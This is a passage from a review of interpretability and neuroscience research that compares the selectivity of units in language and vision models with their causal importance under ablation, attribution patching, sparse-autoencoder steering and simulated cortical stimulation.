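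A larger set of stories produced a clearer but modest result. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, had GPT-5 write 1,400 new items, 100 for each condition, and used them to build eight social localizers. In 20 models, they compared zeroing the localized units with zeroing an equal number of control units that responded almost identically to both kinds of story. Averaged over all models and localizers, removing the localized units impaired social reasoning more, but by their estimates, removing the controls caused about three-quarters as large a drop.

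When Tsvilodub and colleagues analysed the eight localizers separately, only three showed this advantage over the controls. Removing the units found by two of these localizers also made models worse at tracking objects in a story, so the units may do something more general than represent people's beliefs.

### Did the damage come from outlier units?

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) doubt that even the language localizer found a language network. Some "outlier" units have activity up to 20 times as large as that of other units in the same layer, and storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Zeroing them could therefore harm the model's performance on every task, whatever they respond to. Hanna and colleagues argue that a localizer based on differences in activity is likely to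 pick these units because all their values are large.

That last step is doubtful, because the t-statistic doesn't depend on the scale of a unit's activity. If a unit's activity were 20 times larger for every text, the difference between its means and the denominator would both be 20 times larger, leaving t unchanged. The localizer would therefore still pick an outlier unit if its activity reliably differed between sentences and non-words. Such a unit would be selective for language, yet removing it could impair language mainly by disrupting the whole model. Comparing this damage with the damage from removing random units doesn't rule this out, because a random 1% of units contains on average only 1% of the outliers.

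Kryvosheieva and colleagues checked whether their localizer selected outlier units regardless of the text. They took only grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half "ungrammatical", and ran the localizer on two separate halves of the data. The two sets of units overlapped by 1%. This is good evidence that the localizer selected units for their response to grammar, but it doesn't rule out that some of those units were also outliers.

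The advantage of their localized units over random ones also depended on how they ablated the units and how many they ablated. It was 5.9 points when they zeroed 1% of the units, 2.1 points when they instead set the units to the model's average activity, and 2.5 points when they zeroed 5%. In the last two cases, removing random units did much more damage than it did when they zeroed 1%. A stricter test of the outlier explanation would compare the localized units with others whose activity is usually just as large.

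### Choosing neurons by their estimated effect

Attribution patching starts from a pair of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, give the example of 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, where the answers are 101 and 102. The method estimates how much the model's preference for "101" on the first prompt would change if a neuron had the activity it has on the second:

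1. Run the model on both prompts and record every neuron's activity.
2. On the first prompt, measure the lead of "101" over "102", which is the difference between the scores the model gives them before converting scores to probabilities.
3. Calculate the gradient of this lead for every neuron, meaning how fast the lead would change if that neuron's activity rose slightly.
4. Multiply: estimated effect = (activity on the second prompt − activity on the first) × gradient.
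5. Average over many pairs of prompts and rank the neurons.

Suppose three neurons have these values:

| Neuron | Activity for 86 + 15 | Activity for 86 + 16 | Gradient | Estimated effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Y | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Y responds most differently to the two prompts, but its estimated effect is zero because later layers don't use its output, as with unit C in the toy face detector. Z strongly influences the lead, but its attribution score is zero because it responds identically to both prompts. Attribution can therefore miss a neuron that the model needs for all arithmetic.

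In the toy detector, the gradient for each unit is its weight, so this formula gives the unit's exact contribution to the gap between faces and other images. In a real model, the gradient changes as activity changes, so the formula only approximates that contribution. The formula is faster than ablating neurons individually because it scores every neuron using two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation, while ablation requires a separate run for each neuron.

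Attribution scores approximate the effects of ablation with varying accuracy. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* reports a rank correlation of 0.65 between the attribution scores of single neurons and the effects of actually ablating them. Li and Subramani found that two attribution methods often disagree. For the same task and model, only 16% of the neurons chosen by either method were chosen by both.

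Han and colleagues applied attribution patching to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons in the MLP blocks. They then gave the model a different task and, for each problem, replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on the alternative version of that problem.

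| Task used to choose the neurons | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Drop in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9% | 2.5% |

The average within-domain drop is larger than the drop in three of the four domains, presumably because many of the pairs came from formal reasoning. Still, the contrast appeared in every domain and in all six models, and zeroing the neurons or setting them to their means gave similar results. Han and colleagues avoided circularity by choosing neurons for one task and measuring the damage on another.

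Han and colleagues chose their "task-selective" neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, and never measured whether the neurons respond more to one domain than to others. They found that neurons with a large effect on one arithmetic task tend to have a large effect on other formal reasoning tasks and little effect elsewhere, but such neurons might be equally active for arithmetic and for poetry. The result therefore does not show that a neuron's selectivity is a good guide to its importance.

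Attribution does require a neuron to respond somewhat differently to different prompts, since a neuron like Z scores zero. But a neuron can respond differently to 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 without preferring arithmetic to other text. A fair comparison of the two methods would require choosing equal numbers of neurons by localizer and by attribution in the same models, and removing each set in the same way. The contrast between the results of Jamaa and colleagues and those of Han and colleagues does not provide such a comparison, because the two experiments also differed in the models, the kind of unit, the share of units removed and the values that replaced their activity.

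Hanna and colleagues had used a related attribution method a year earlier and found much less overlap among language tasks. They identified the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that five smaller models needed for each of ten tasks. Two language tasks typically shared 15% of their combined connections, only slightly more than the 11% shared by a language task and a task involving reasoning or knowledge. So whether a model seems to have a distinct system for language depends partly on whether researchers look at neurons or at the connections between larger components.

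### How small a group can researchers measure?

In a model with a million neurons, the top 0.1% still contains 1,000. Effects become much harder to measure as the group shrinks. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, the typical effect of ablating one neuron in a small reasoning model was too small to distinguish from rounding errors, and rankings of single neurons did not replicate across two halves of the data. Even for groups of 30 neurons, the rankings from the two halves correlated only weakly (0.37).

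The effects of removing single neurons also did not sum to the effect of removing them together. In 45 of 50 groups of 100 neurons, removing the whole group made the model's reasoning worse. But when the researcher removed the same neurons one at a time and added up the 100 changes, the sum predicted an improvement in all 50 groups. The paper's explanation is that individual effects cancel out. A slight error in the same direction in every measurement could also explain the mismatch, because the typical single effect was smaller than the measurement floor and adding up 100 of them would also add up the errors.

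These measurements come from only one family of models and only from mathematical problems. Still, they mean that a researcher who ranks single neurons by the average damage from removing them could find no correlation between that ranking and selectivity, even if damage and selectivity were related.

Small test sets cause similar problems. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four models with 0.4 to 57 million parameters, not counting those that represent words. In each layer, they selected up to 20 neurons whose activity distinguished the part a phrase plays in a sentence, such as "Agent" (who did something) or "Time" (when it happened). They set these neurons' weights to zero and then trained the models to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?".

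Removing the Agent neurons lowered scores on Agent questions by 2.9 and 1.9 percentage points in the two smallest models, but raised them by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two largest. Removing the Time neurons lowered scores on Time questions in all four models, by 2.4 to 4.9 points. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that larger models reorganise, so that Agent neurons begin to interfere with the task they seem suited for, while Time neurons remain important.

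The evidence about Time neurons is very weak. All the scores on Time questions are multiples of about 2.4 points, which fits a test with about 41 questions, so each drop is only one or two answers. The gain of 14.4 points for Agent neurons is probably about 15 answers out of 104, which is harder to attribute to chance, although it comes from a single training run. The harm from removing Agent neurons also shrank or reversed as models got larger in two other model families, with five runs each. Because the models were trained on the questions after the neurons were removed, the experiment tests whether the neurons help a model learn the task, not whether a finished model relies on them.

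### Shared parts and self-repair

Removing units can harm many tasks at once because the tasks rely on some of the same parts of the model. Li and Subramani showed that the attention heads and MLP blocks that matter for one task mostly matter for others too. In one Llama model, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads mattered for all six tasks, which ranged from addition to science questions. One of those heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which is not specific to any task.

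Li and Subramani also removed only the parts that belonged to one task's set and not to another's. For most tasks, removing these parts harmed other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception. Removing its parts cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Single MLP neurons were far more specific. Removing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing other tasks' neurons did, depending on the attribution method.

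Similar sharing could explain why the localizers for social and mathematical reasoning found such unspecific units. Every later layer can read every number in the residual stream, so zeroing one number may disturb many unrelated calculations. An MLP neuron is only one of many components whose outputs are added together to produce each number.

Removing a fixed list of neurons can also have weak effects because the list covers only part of what the model uses. In Li and Subramani's experiments, most of the neurons that mattered for one example did not recur across the task, so removing the recurring ones left most of them in place.

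A third reason is self-repair, in which later parts of the model change their activity in ways that make up for a missing part. Suppose an attention head adds 3 points to the right answer's lead over a wrong one. If nothing else changed, removing the head would cut the lead by 3. But if a later head then adds 2 points more than before, the lead falls by only 1, and the first head looks a third as important as it is in the intact model.

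*The Hydra Effect* reports this kind of compensation between attention layers, even in models trained without dropout. It also finds that late MLP blocks normally reduce the score of the leading answer. When an ablation lowers that score, these blocks reduce it less, which again hides part of the damage. Many models also divide the residual stream by its size before producing the output, so removing one large contribution slightly increases the effect of the others.

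Self-repair happens while the model processes a single text, without any change to its weights. Monkeys, by contrast, can take hundreds of trials to recover after part of their cortex is silenced. Self-repair also differs from the redundancy of units A and B in the toy detector, which are both active all the time.

Self-repair could help explain why removing the top localized units had so little effect in Jamaa and colleagues' experiment. It doesn't explain well why removing the least active units did more harm on MATH, unless models repair the loss of selective units better than the loss of others. Researchers could test that by measuring each unit's direct contribution to the output and comparing it with the damage from removing the unit.

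## Amplifying selective neurons and features in language models

Researchers also amplify units in language models to test whether the units' activity is sufficient to change what a model writes. An early demonstration used a network trained only to predict text one character at a time.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. This older design reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it. The training used no labels for whether a review was favourable, yet one of the network's 4,096 units took clearly different values after favourable and unfavourable reviews. A cut-off on this "sentiment neuron" alone classified 92.30% of film reviews correctly. A classifier that used all the units was only slightly more accurate, at 92.88%.

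Radford and colleagues then fixed the neuron's value while the network generated new reviews. At +1 it wrote lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 lines such as "A waste of time and money." The negative reviews sometimes included praise, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They showed a handful of random samples and did not measure a success rate, but the text changed in the direction expected from the neuron's selectivity.

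Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether the sentiment neuron is needed to recognise sentiment. They trained simple classifiers on the network's units, with and without that neuron.

| Reviews | All units | Without the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, first set | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
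| Short film reviews, second set | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Product reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| Full-length film reviews | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered performance by about half a percentage point on three datasets and raised it by a tenth of a point on the fourth. On the first dataset, classifiers that used 100 random units usually outperformed one that used only the sentiment neuron. The other units therefore also contain plenty of information about sentiment.

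But Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron only from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier each time. They didn't ablate it while the network was writing. The neuron is sufficient to shift the sentiment of the network's reviews, but it remains unclear whether the network needs it to write them.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so amplifying one could have several unrelated effects. Researchers often amplify the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a small second network that learns to rewrite the activity of one layer as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero:

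a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.

Here x is the layer's activity, a is the list of feature activations, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. The function σ sets low values to zero. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping few features active at once.

Each feature has a decoder direction, the pattern of activity it adds to the layer when active. A feature is therefore a weighted combination of units, but researchers can record and drive it much as they would a neuron. Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the model's activity while it generates text.

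### Input and output scores

Researchers usually choose which features to steer by looking at the text that activates them most. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this often selects the wrong features. They give each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would promote most if the model skipped all later layers.

The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, Arad and colleagues give the model the words "In my experience," and drive the feature hard. They take the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

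P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability.

The output score is P when the feature is driven minus P when it is not. If driving the feature raises a listed token's probability from almost zero to 0.8 and makes it the top prediction, the score is about 0.8.

One feature in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, was active for the word "primary". Its input score was 0.82 and its output score was 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat the word "school". A feature in a later layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list contained only words for hair. At the best strength, the model continued "She saw" by describing a girl whose hair was a mess.

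The "primary" feature did affect the output, though. The model continued as if it had just read "primary", but the output score doesn't reflect this because it counts only listed tokens. An input score of 0 also doesn't mean that the "hair" feature is unselective. A feature that was active only after "she combed her" and promoted "hair" would be highly selective and still score 0. Because both scores use the same list, they can't show in general whether selectivity predicts causal importance.

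Few of the 6,800 features that Arad and colleagues sampled from two sizes of Gemma 2 had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in between both scores were low. The few features that scored high on both often promoted a word that goes with the expected one. For example, a "contact" feature made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

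In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare the weights that activate a feature with the model's input tokens, and the feature's decoder direction with the model's output tokens, instead of using one shared list for both. In Llama-3.1-8B, many early features matched a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the model. The share that matched a group of output tokens rose from near zero to over half at the last layer. The change with depth therefore does not come only from using one list.

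Liu and Deng also removed features to test their predicted effects on output. In at least 88% of comparisons, removing a feature changed the score of its predicted token more than removing a control feature with an equally large decoder direction did.

### Choosing features to steer

Arad and colleagues report that selecting features by output score made steering two to three times as effective. They tested this on AxBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge rates steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, following instructions and including the intended concept.

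| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, result published with AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The reported gain is relative to the published result. Compared with the paper's own rerun, selection improved steering by a factor of 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. The selected features also cover fewer concepts, because a concept is left out of the average if its feature fails the test.

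Activity can be a better guide when researchers measure it against labelled data. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature scored well if it was often active in posts with a tag and rarely active in posts without it, which is close to ordinary selectivity. When they also filtered by output score, the remaining features steered nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. Features chosen by activity alone were still "surprisingly causal" of their labels. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, which AxBench's creators had not done, so better selection may not explain all of the improvement.

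The correlation between a feature's activity and a model's output is a poor predictor of how much steering the feature changes that output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) predicted how steering would change the log-probability of the right answer in four models. They made one prediction from how the answer's probability varied with the feature's activity across ordinary prompts, and another from the gradient. For small steering steps on the features that seemed most strongly linked to the answer, the first prediction was typically more than 100 times too large, while the gradient prediction was almost exact.

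A feature can rise and fall with the output without the model using it, like unit C in the toy face detector. The gradient has limits too, and its predictions were badly wrong for most features when Guo and colleagues raised them to five times their highest observed activation.

In the same models, the gradient correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for activity. The figure for activity looks worse than guessing partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. Activity was measured only at the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for features that were active only at earlier tokens.

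Features also differ in how strongly researchers must amplify them to change a model's behaviour. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) took features that had passed a test like the output score and measured the least amplification that made a model refuse 10 percentage points more requests. In one Gemma model, this ranged from 2 to 10 on the paper's scale. Features with decoder directions close to those of many others tended to need less, with a rank correlation of up to −0.55, perhaps because amplifying one also amplifies its neighbours. Similarly, electrical current in monkey IT cortex had more effect at face-selective sites with face-selective neighbours.

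### Single neurons and whole directions in 17 models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They built their steering directions without an autoencoder. For Paris, they averaged a layer's activity over sentences about Paris and subtracted the average for neutral sentences. They added this direction and measured how much the probability of words such as "Eiffel" rose relative to words about Tokyo. To avoid inflated results, they chose the layer and steering strength using some concepts and tested them on others.

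Steering had a significant effect in every model. In one example, steering along the Paris direction moved a story about a woman drinking her morning coffee to a Parisian street with a view of the Eiffel Tower. Increasing the strength by less than a factor of two reduced the text to repetitions of "Parisian" and "France".

By contrast, setting the single neuron most selective for a concept to a chosen value degraded the text without introducing the concept. This suggests that even the most selective neuron is not sufficient to introduce a concept, but some of these neurons may not have been very selective. In one representative model, the chosen neurons' d′ was about 6 on the sentences used to choose them and only about 2 on new ones. For several concepts, d′ was lower than for made-up concepts. Some neurons probably scored well by luck, as with the localizers based on only ten stories of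 each kind.

Comparing models at the same raw steering strength can also mislead. Across the Qwen3 models, the same raw setting added a push equal to 12% to 27% of the size of the layer's activity. Larger models at first seemed easier to steer, but the trend was no longer significant once Wu and colleagues expressed strength as a share of the size of the layer's activity.

The audit also compared selectivity with attribution as ways to choose which neurons to remove, which the localizer experiments had not done. Wu and colleagues ranked neurons for Chinese and English by each method and set the top fraction to zero. With attribution, removing "Chinese" neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing "English" neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. They repeated the test in nine models using selectivity, measured by how differently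 neurons responded to the two languages, and found a significant effect for each language in seven of them.

Wu and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the asymmetry, but by these counts the asymmetry disappears. In the nine models, attribution worked better for Chinese (nine against seven) and selectivity for English (seven against at most five). Neither method was reliably better, and small differences mean little with only 12 test sentences per language.

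### Does a feature always have the same effect?

Testing a feature at only one steering strength can lead researchers to mislabel it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in a small Qwen model that was most active when the model said it was only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature strongly enough reduced this to zero. At half that strength, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent.

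They also found three features that seemed dispensable individually but not together. Pushing the model away from any one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact, but pushing it away from all three filled the text with placeholders. A strict test found such placeholders in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 after equally disruptive pushes in random directions.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call the three features jointly necessary. But they subtracted a fixed amount of each feature's direction even where the feature was inactive, which can create activity that never occurs naturally. Ablating the features would be a better test of whether the model normally uses them to write recipes.

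A feature's effect can also change with the text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and compared how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They found a consistent direction of change in only three of 239 cases where a feature was active in nearly all prompts for a task, such as copying a word or applying a made-up rule. Among features linked to the country a city belongs to, they found one for only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data, although the effects of about a fifth varied in only a few ways.

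These features can still be very important. In one task, the model had to find certain trigger words and give the label that earlier examples had paired with them. Removing nine features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94% on average. A feature that helps with copying has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so adding the same direction every time may not reproduce its effect.

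Hoang and colleagues tested one layer near the middle of a small Gemma model, a depth at which Arad and colleagues found low output scores. Features closer to the output may have more consistent effects.

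## Network models that predict the behavioural effects of stimulating or silencing cortex

Researchers can choose exactly which units to ablate or amplify in an artificial network. Prince and colleagues, for example, removed every face unit from an image network. In cortex, an electrode or an injection of muscimol affects whichever neurons are nearby, whatever they respond to. An ordinary image network can't simulate this because its units have no physical layout. Each unit in a feature map corresponds to a place in the image, but the feature maps have no spatial arrangement relative to each other, so nobody can work out which units would lie within a millimetre of an electrode.

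### Giving units positions on a sheet

A topographic network has a fixed place on a flat sheet for every unit. Training changes what the units respond to but not where they are. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, trained such networks to minimise

loss = task loss + 0.25 × (spatial losses of all layers added together).

The task loss is low when the network represents altered versions of the same picture similarly, so training needs no category labels. The spatial loss of a layer is

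spatial loss = 1 − Corr(r, D), with D = 1 / (d + 1).

For a pair of units in the same small neighbourhood, r is the correlation between their responses to many images, and D is a measure of their closeness based on d, the distance between them. Corr(r, D) is the correlation between r and D across many such pairs.

Suppose three pairs of units are 0.25, 1 and 3 millimetres apart, so D is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25. If the responses within these pairs correlate at 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the closest units are the most alike and the spatial loss is almost 0. If the correlations come in the opposite order, the loss is almost 2, its maximum. A network can't minimise this loss by making all its units alike, because the loss is low only when nearby units are more similar than distant ones.

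The spatial loss indirectly penalises long connections. Neurons with similar responses probably need many connections with each other, and these are shorter when the neurons are close together. With this loss, clusters that prefer faces and other categories form in the deepest layer, which represents IT cortex. Some competing models penalise connection length directly and also develop clusters for faces, objects and scenes.

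### Simulating an electrode, a drug or a light

To simulate an experiment, researchers also need a perturbation module, a rule that converts the experimenter's settings, such as the amount of muscimol, into a change in each unit's activity according to its distance from the intervention site. Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects*, built one module each for microstimulation, muscimol and optogenetic silencing. The muscimol and optogenetic modules lower the activity of units near the site. The researchers set all three modules using only measurements of how neurons respond to each intervention, not the behaviour they wanted to predict.

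Mehrer and colleagues give the formula for microstimulation:

Δr = min(r_base + γ × f, r_max) × exp(−d / λ).

Δr is the change in a unit's firing rate, and d is its distance from the electrode. The baseline rate r_base is 30 spikes a second, f is the number of pulses a second, and γ is the number of extra spikes per pulse. The cap r_max, 200 spikes a second, prevents unrealistically high rates. The constant λ determines how far the effect spreads, and it increases with the current.

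Mehrer and colleagues used 300 pulses a second in their monkeys but don't give values for γ or λ, so this example assumes that γ is 1 and λ is 0.5 millimetres. At the electrode, 30 + 300 = 330 exceeds the cap, so the first factor is 200. A unit 0.1 millimetres away gains 200 × exp(−0.2), or 164 spikes a second, and a unit 1.5 millimetres away gains 200 × exp(−3), or 10. The table also includes a slower pulse rate and a stronger current.

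| Distance from the electrode | 300 pulses a second, λ = 0.5 mm | 100 pulses a second, λ = 0.5 mm | 300 pulses a second, λ = 1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | +164 | +106 | +181 |
| 1.5 mm | +10 | +6 | +45 |

Doubling λ increases the near unit's extra activity by only about 10%, but more than quadruples the far unit's. If the far unit belongs to a cluster with a different preference, the stronger current adds a conflicting signal, as strong currents in MT probably did.

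The formula gives the same boost to every unit at the same distance, whereas real current excites some cells and misses their neighbours. It also assumes that a stronger current reaches further, but in the computer model of *Stoney vs Histed*, which Mehrer and colleagues cite as one basis for their module, a stronger current activated more cells within the same volume. Mehrer and colleagues leave open whether stimulation should add to a unit's activity or multiply it.

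### Reproducing earlier monkey experiments

The last part of the simulation is a readout that turns activity into choices. In *Deep Topographic Models Predict the Behavioral Effects of Neural Perturbations*, a 2021 poster on an earlier version of the work, Schrimpf, Mc Grath and DiCarlo trained a linear classifier on the unperturbed activity of the network's IT layer, for example to tell bears, dogs, chairs, elephants and planes apart. They then perturbed one site on a sheet 10 millimetres square and measured how much worse the classifier did.

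The layout matters because the classifier adds up weighted activity. Suppose current raises the firing rate of each of 100 units by 164 spikes a second. If every unit has a weight of 0.01 for "face", the face score rises by 164. If each weight is equally likely to be 0.01 or −0.01, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 16, in either direction. A local perturbation therefore has a large and predictable effect only where neighbouring units have similar weights.

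Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) simulated four studies of monkey IT cortex. Two had used microstimulation, one while monkeys told faces from other images (Afraz, Kiani and Esteky) and one while they compared pairs of faces (Moeller and colleagues). The other two had silenced small regions while monkeys judged whether a face was male or female (Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo) or chose between two objects (Rajalingham and DiCarlo). The study of gender judgements counted as two tests because it had used two silencing methods, muscimol and light.

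The topographic network reproduced the main result in all five tests, but with a random layout it did so in only one. Small regions of a random layout all contain much the same mixture of units, so a simulated injection can't affect performance on faces at one site and spare it at another.

To pass, a network had to reproduce only the central qualitative claim of the monkey study, so it could pass while getting the size of the effect wrong. The five passes also cover only images on the side opposite the treated hemisphere. In the 2021 poster, Schrimpf and colleagues said the match with one of these experiments held "to a first extent". Rajalingham, Lee and DiCarlo (2018) had found, in *Selective behavioral deficits from focal inactivation of primate inferior temporal (IT) cortex*, that topographic networks were only slightly better than randomly arranged ones at matching the effects of muscimol.

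A random layout is also a weak baseline. Someone with only a map of face selectivity could have guessed that stimulating face-selective sites affects judgements of faces and that silencing them makes those judgements worse. These guesses cover four of the five tests. Only the fifth, on pairs of objects such as dog and bear, clearly needs more than the map, because the strength of the neurons' responses didn't predict for which pairs performance would drop. A better test would compare the size of each predicted effect with a prediction from selectivity alone.

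### Choosing sites in a network before stimulating monkeys

Schrimpf and colleagues already knew the results they were trying to reproduce. Mehrer and colleagues instead used topographic networks to plan new experiments in two monkeys:

1. The monkeys looked at 4,000 computer-generated images while grids of electrodes recorded from their IT cortex.
2. The researchers compared 43 trained networks and selected those whose deepest layer best predicted the recordings.
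3. They moved a simulated grid of 64 electrodes around the network's sheet until its responses best matched those of the real grid. This paired every electrode with a place on the sheet.
4. For each candidate electrode, they generated sequences of seven images, designed to change the activity at that electrode step by step while leaving activity at the others alone.
5. They simulated current at the matching place and chose the combinations of electrode and images with the largest predicted effects.

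In the experiment, a monkey saw one of the seven images for 200 milliseconds. The first and last images of the sequence then appeared, and the monkey looked at whichever seemed more similar to the one it had just seen. On a random half of the trials, the researchers stimulated the chosen site with 50 microamps for 200 milliseconds. The network's choice was the end image whose activity pattern was more like that of the image it had been shown. For both monkeys and networks, the score was how much stimulation changed the area under the psychometric curve.

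In the first experiment, the predicted and observed shifts correlated at 0.53 across both monkeys, so the predictions accounted for about 28% of the variation. The correlation was significant in each monkey separately, but the 95% intervals were wide, from 0.20 to 0.89 in one and from 0.16 to 0.85 in the other.

Only one monkey took part in the second experiment, because the signals from the other's electrodes had deteriorated. This time the current significantly shifted the monkey's choices in the intended direction, but the network no longer predicted which sites would have larger effects. The preprint of *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) gives the correlation as 0.09, a figure the final paper omits.

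| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 2 | 1 |
| Sites in the monkey that did both | 13 | 9 |
| Correlation of predicted and observed shifts | 0.53 (p = 0.0012) | 0.09 (p = 0.8) |
| Average shift in the intended direction | Not significant | Significant (p = 0.043) |

A good model should rank the sites well and shift choices in the right direction on average, but neither experiment showed both. In the first, the network ranked the sites fairly well, but the average shift was not significant, so the current must have pushed choices the wrong way at some sites. In the second, the average shift was in the right direction, but the network did not rank the sites well.

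Mehrer and colleagues mainly blame worsening signals for the failed ranking. Between the two experiments, recordings became significantly less reliable at 72% of the monkey's 1,024 electrodes. However, a network-to-brain mapping fitted in February, at the time of the first experiment, predicted the June recordings as well as one fitted in June. The small number of sites may be a better explanation. With nine sites, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.7. That range includes zero and the 0.53 of the first experiment, so the second experiment is only weak evidence against the first.

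The network also overestimated the effects. In the plot of the first experiment, the axis for the predicted shifts goes up to 1.4, while the axis for the monkeys' shifts stops at about 0.6. The correlation doesn't reflect this error, because it would be the same if every prediction were twice as large. So the network may help an experimenter choose between sites, but it can't yet accurately predict the size of the effect.

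In the second experiment, the network's distinctive contribution was to predict which sites and images would produce the larger shifts. The direction of the shift could be predicted without a topographic network. The researchers generated the image sequences from recordings at each electrode, so one end of a sequence showed what excited the neurons there and the other end showed the opposite. Anyone who expected current to act like the neurons' preferred image could have predicted the direction from this alone, as Newsome and colleagues did in MT.

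To isolate that contribution, the researchers would need to stimulate randomly chosen sites with randomly chosen sequences, or choose sites by their selectivity alone. Mehrer and colleagues list the random baseline, and a test of whether topography matters at all, as future work. They cannot do either in these animals, because surgeons have removed the failing electrodes. Topography needs its own test because a network can predict neural responses well without having the right layout. In one of their checks, a network without the spatial loss predicted the recordings from one monkey about as well as the topographic network did.

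### Picturing the effect of simulated current

Mehrer and colleagues also translated the network's activity, with and without simulated current, into pictures. To do this, they used a linear mapping from the network's deepest layer to an image generator, trained only on activity without simulated current. Simulating current at a highly face-selective site turned a cat's tail into a second face in one picture and enlarged a bear's face in another. Stimulating sites with low face selectivity didn't reliably produce such changes.

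The pictures resemble the "facephenes" that Schalk and colleagues' patient described, but they are weak evidence about what a monkey would see. The simulated current went up to 1,000 microamps, twenty times what the monkeys received. The image generator can produce only the kinds of picture it has learned, so it may turn an unnatural pattern of activity into a normal-looking face. The perceptograms of Shahbazi and colleagues are better evidence, because the monkeys confused those images with stimulation. A useful test would be to simulate stimulation at a site in a network matched to a monkey's brain, then check whether that monkey confuses the resulting picture with real stimulation of the same site.

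### One sheet for vision, sound and language

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) extended the approach beyond vision in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They further trained Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts video, sound and text, with a spatial loss. They placed all its layers on a single sheet, whereas earlier topographic networks had a separate sheet for each layer. Clusters formed that were selective for faces, scenes, speech or meaningful sentences, among other things.

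The researchers calculated the average activity for faces minus the average for other categories. They added this pattern to selected units to drive the face units, and subtracted it to suppress them. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision part reduced face identification almost to zero but left recognition of bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Suppressing units selective for one of those other categories only slightly impaired face identification. When 15% of the face-selective units were driven, the model's output indicated a face for nearly every image. Driving body, scene or object units had much weaker effects.

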